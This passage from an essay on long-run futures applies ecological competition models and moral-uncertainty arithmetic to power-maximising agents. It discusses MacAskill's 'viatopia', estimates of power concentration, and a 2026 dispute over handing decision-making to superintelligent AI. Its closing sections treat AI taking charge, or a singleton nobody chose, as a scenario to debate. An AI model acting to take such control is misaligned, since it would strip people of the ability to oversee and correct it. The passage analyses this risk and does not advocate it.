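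Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two species that live on exactly the same resources can't coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in test tubes. Each did well alone, but when they shared their food, one eliminated the other. He also found pairs that could live together because they fed in different parts of the tube. Ecologists call such a separate way of living a niche.

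The standard model of two competing species shows how different their niches have to be. Suppose a territory could support 100 fitness-maximisers if they had it to themselves, or 90 musicians. Let *a* measure how much their needs overlap, from 0 if they use entirely different resources to 1 if they use the same ones. If both types survive, their numbers settle at

fitness-maximisers = (100 − 90*a*) / (1 − *a*²)

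musicians = (90 − 100*a*) / (1 − *a*²)

| Overlap (*a*) | Fitness-maximisers | Musicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 |

The musicians survive as long as the overlap is below 0.9. How fast the two types multiply affects how quickly their numbers settle, but not who survives. So a less efficient way of life can last without protection if it has its own niche, which is what Bostrom hoped eudaemonic agents might find.

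Highly intelligent agents might have fewer separate niches than animals do. A fish can't take a bird's food, but an agent that can learn any trade and redesign its own body could take almost anyone's. Energy and matter are also useful for nearly every purpose. And if all agents can copy each other's best strategies, as the strategy-stealing assumption says, they'll behave similarly while the competition lasts.

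Variety can also survive if no strategy beats all the others. In a cycle of three or more strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors, whichever becomes common helps the one that beats it to spread. Carlsmith said in the discussion that competitiveness isn't a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. His example illustrates niches rather than a cycle, because the winner depends on the place.

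Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied such a cycle in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain made a poison, one was vulnerable to it, and one was resistant. The resistant strain outgrew the poison-making one because making poison slowed growth. The vulnerable strain outgrew the resistant one because resistance also slowed growth. On the surface of a dish, where bacteria competed only with their neighbours, all three strains survived. In a shaken flask, where all the bacteria competed with one another, only the resistant strain survived. The poison-making strain wiped out the vulnerable one, and the resistant strain then displaced the poison-making one.

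Cycles therefore don't guarantee variety if everyone in the world competes with everyone else. Hanson's merging world culture looks more like the flask, while settlements many light years apart would be more like the dish. A central authority that removed every barrier between its members could reduce variety even if it never suppressed anyone.

But all this concerns diversity of traits. Weeds grow in many different ways, yet natural selection has shaped all of them to spread. Similarly, a world of power-maximisers could contain millions of different bodies, skills and tactics, and look far more varied than Earth does today, but have almost no diversity of values because everyone in it would want only to grow.

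Someone suggested that such a world might contain good things nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith replied that a particular good thing is unlikely to appear by accident, and that it would probably have to help whoever has it gain power.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and the replies

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximising values, despite the risks. He thinks a world of power-maximisers could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let competition run. He also thinks such a world might turn out acceptable, and compares it to wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying.

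The participant who gave defenders an 80% chance of having the advantage in space thought he was overstating the danger. On that person's estimate, leaving power-maximisers completely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. This figure seems to assume that power-maximisers hold almost nothing when the race ends. If they had already claimed a share *s*, they would burn it even where defence was strong, and the expected loss would be

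0.2 + 0.8*s*

That is 28% if they start with a tenth of everything and 60% if they start with half. A strong defence therefore makes it more urgent to prevent power-maximisers from gaining an early lead. The participant agreed that people would need serious precautions until they were sure that defenders had the advantage.

Another questioner asked what would happen if a civilisation that restrained its own competition eventually met aliens who hadn't restrained theirs. Carlsmith conceded that it would lose, or at least end up in a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. Bostrom saw the same problem for a single society that protects eudaemonic agents, but between civilisations, nobody could form a larger union to solve it.

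Someone else argued that markets reward goodness, because sellers have to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has resources. Two unconscious machines, one wanting staples and the other paperclips, could trade efficiently forever without making anyone happier. This reply is convincing for a world that machines own, but much less so for one in which people with ordinary wishes still own most things. Whether markets reward goodness therefore depends largely on who owns things before markets take over.

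### A society that keeps its options open

If people don't know which future is best, they might put off the choice and first make sure that they can choose well. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. People can often recognise a good intermediate stage without knowing their destination. For example, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education would help her.

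MacAskill rejects two alternatives. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it. He objects that every generation has been confident it knew what a perfect society looked like, and later generations have found its plans appalling. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he thinks that when AI far surpasses human abilities, people will face many huge problems at once and will need some way to decide which matter most.

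He suggests that a society should have things that are useful whatever its members want, just as health and money are useful to almost any individual. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. A society also needs conditions that help it choose well, such as a wide range of possible futures, people who reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

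A reader asked when this would lead to different choices from ordinary problem-solving, since reformers already want wealth and safety. One example might be an early auction of the stars, which a problem-solver might support because it would settle a dispute quickly. Someone who wanted to keep many futures possible would want to wait.

### Why moral uncertainty favours variety

MacAskill's essay doesn't discuss how many moral views should survive, but a society probably couldn't keep its options open if hardly anyone still believed in the alternatives. The case for variety is not simple, though. Suppose there are three moral views, with a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. A future based entirely on the right view is worth 100, and one based on a wrong view is worth nothing.

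| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Give everything to the likeliest view | 50 |
| Divide everything equally forever | 33 |
| Divide everything equally, if the first resources do the most good | 58 |
| Keep all three, debate for a time, then choose | 66.5 |

The second row shows that doubt alone isn't a reason for diversity. Sharing guarantees that the right view gets a third of everything, but backing the view most likely to be right does better on average.

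The third row assumes that value rises with the square root of a view's share of resources, so a third of the resources brings 58% of the possible value. This could be true if people with different views want different things. For example, one group might want a protected wilderness and another a great many happy people, and both could get most of what they want in a large universe.

In the last row, debate has a 40% chance of revealing the right view, and otherwise people give everything to the likeliest one. Waiting costs 5% of the total, so the expected value is

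0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) = 66.5

This is the strongest reason for variety, and it is close to Mill's. It requires people who still hold the less popular views and can live by them, because readers can't put objections to a description in a library or see from it how a way of life turns out in practice. It also leaves room for a fourth view that nobody has thought of yet.

The 40% depends on good arguments winning debates. But ideas also compete, and if some views spread more easily than others, as Carlsmith fears, a long debate could select the catchiest one. The society would need to change the fitness function for ideas through rules that reward accuracy more than persuasiveness.

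### Who would enforce it

Waiting works only if nobody acts while the others are still thinking. A single group that launched probes to every star could end the debate for everyone. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions, but he doesn't say who would defend them. The defender would have to be strong enough to stop every race for power, but leave the final choice to others. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader wondered how AI companies and the public would agree on this before they made irreversible changes. Another suggested that society should stay in viatopia forever and never treat any answer as final. That would protect variety indefinitely, but it would require a permanent defender.

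The most obvious enforcers are also among the people most likely to abuse the role. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, and the figure is not higher mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it. These estimates are largely guesses, but his reasoning suggests that rival centres of power protect people now, and that an enforcer with no rivals would remove that protection.

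A reader of MacAskill's essay proposed doing without a special enforcer. Governments would ensure there was more than one superintelligence, tax activities that harm others, and rely on markets for the rest. Another reader replied that an efficient market can leave one person with everything and eight billion in misery, so the proposal would depend heavily on redistribution. A government that could break up and tax superintelligences would also have to be extremely powerful.

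### The 2026 dispute about handing power to AI

Alexander had hoped in 2014 that a superhuman machine would do the enforcing. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken in favor of human control. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it.

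The argument continued into December. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's earlier writing is evidence against his denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He is more troubled that the companies reject a handover without having a stable alternative. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

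Alexander still seems to favour a handover under strict conditions. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a recent essay in which he says he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, argues that many people in the industry expect AI to take charge but don't think it would be good. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says they share only "the intuition that it is inevitable". If companies and states hand over power mainly because they fear falling behind, competition could produce a singleton that hardly anyone chose, which is close to what Assadi means by an evolutionary future.
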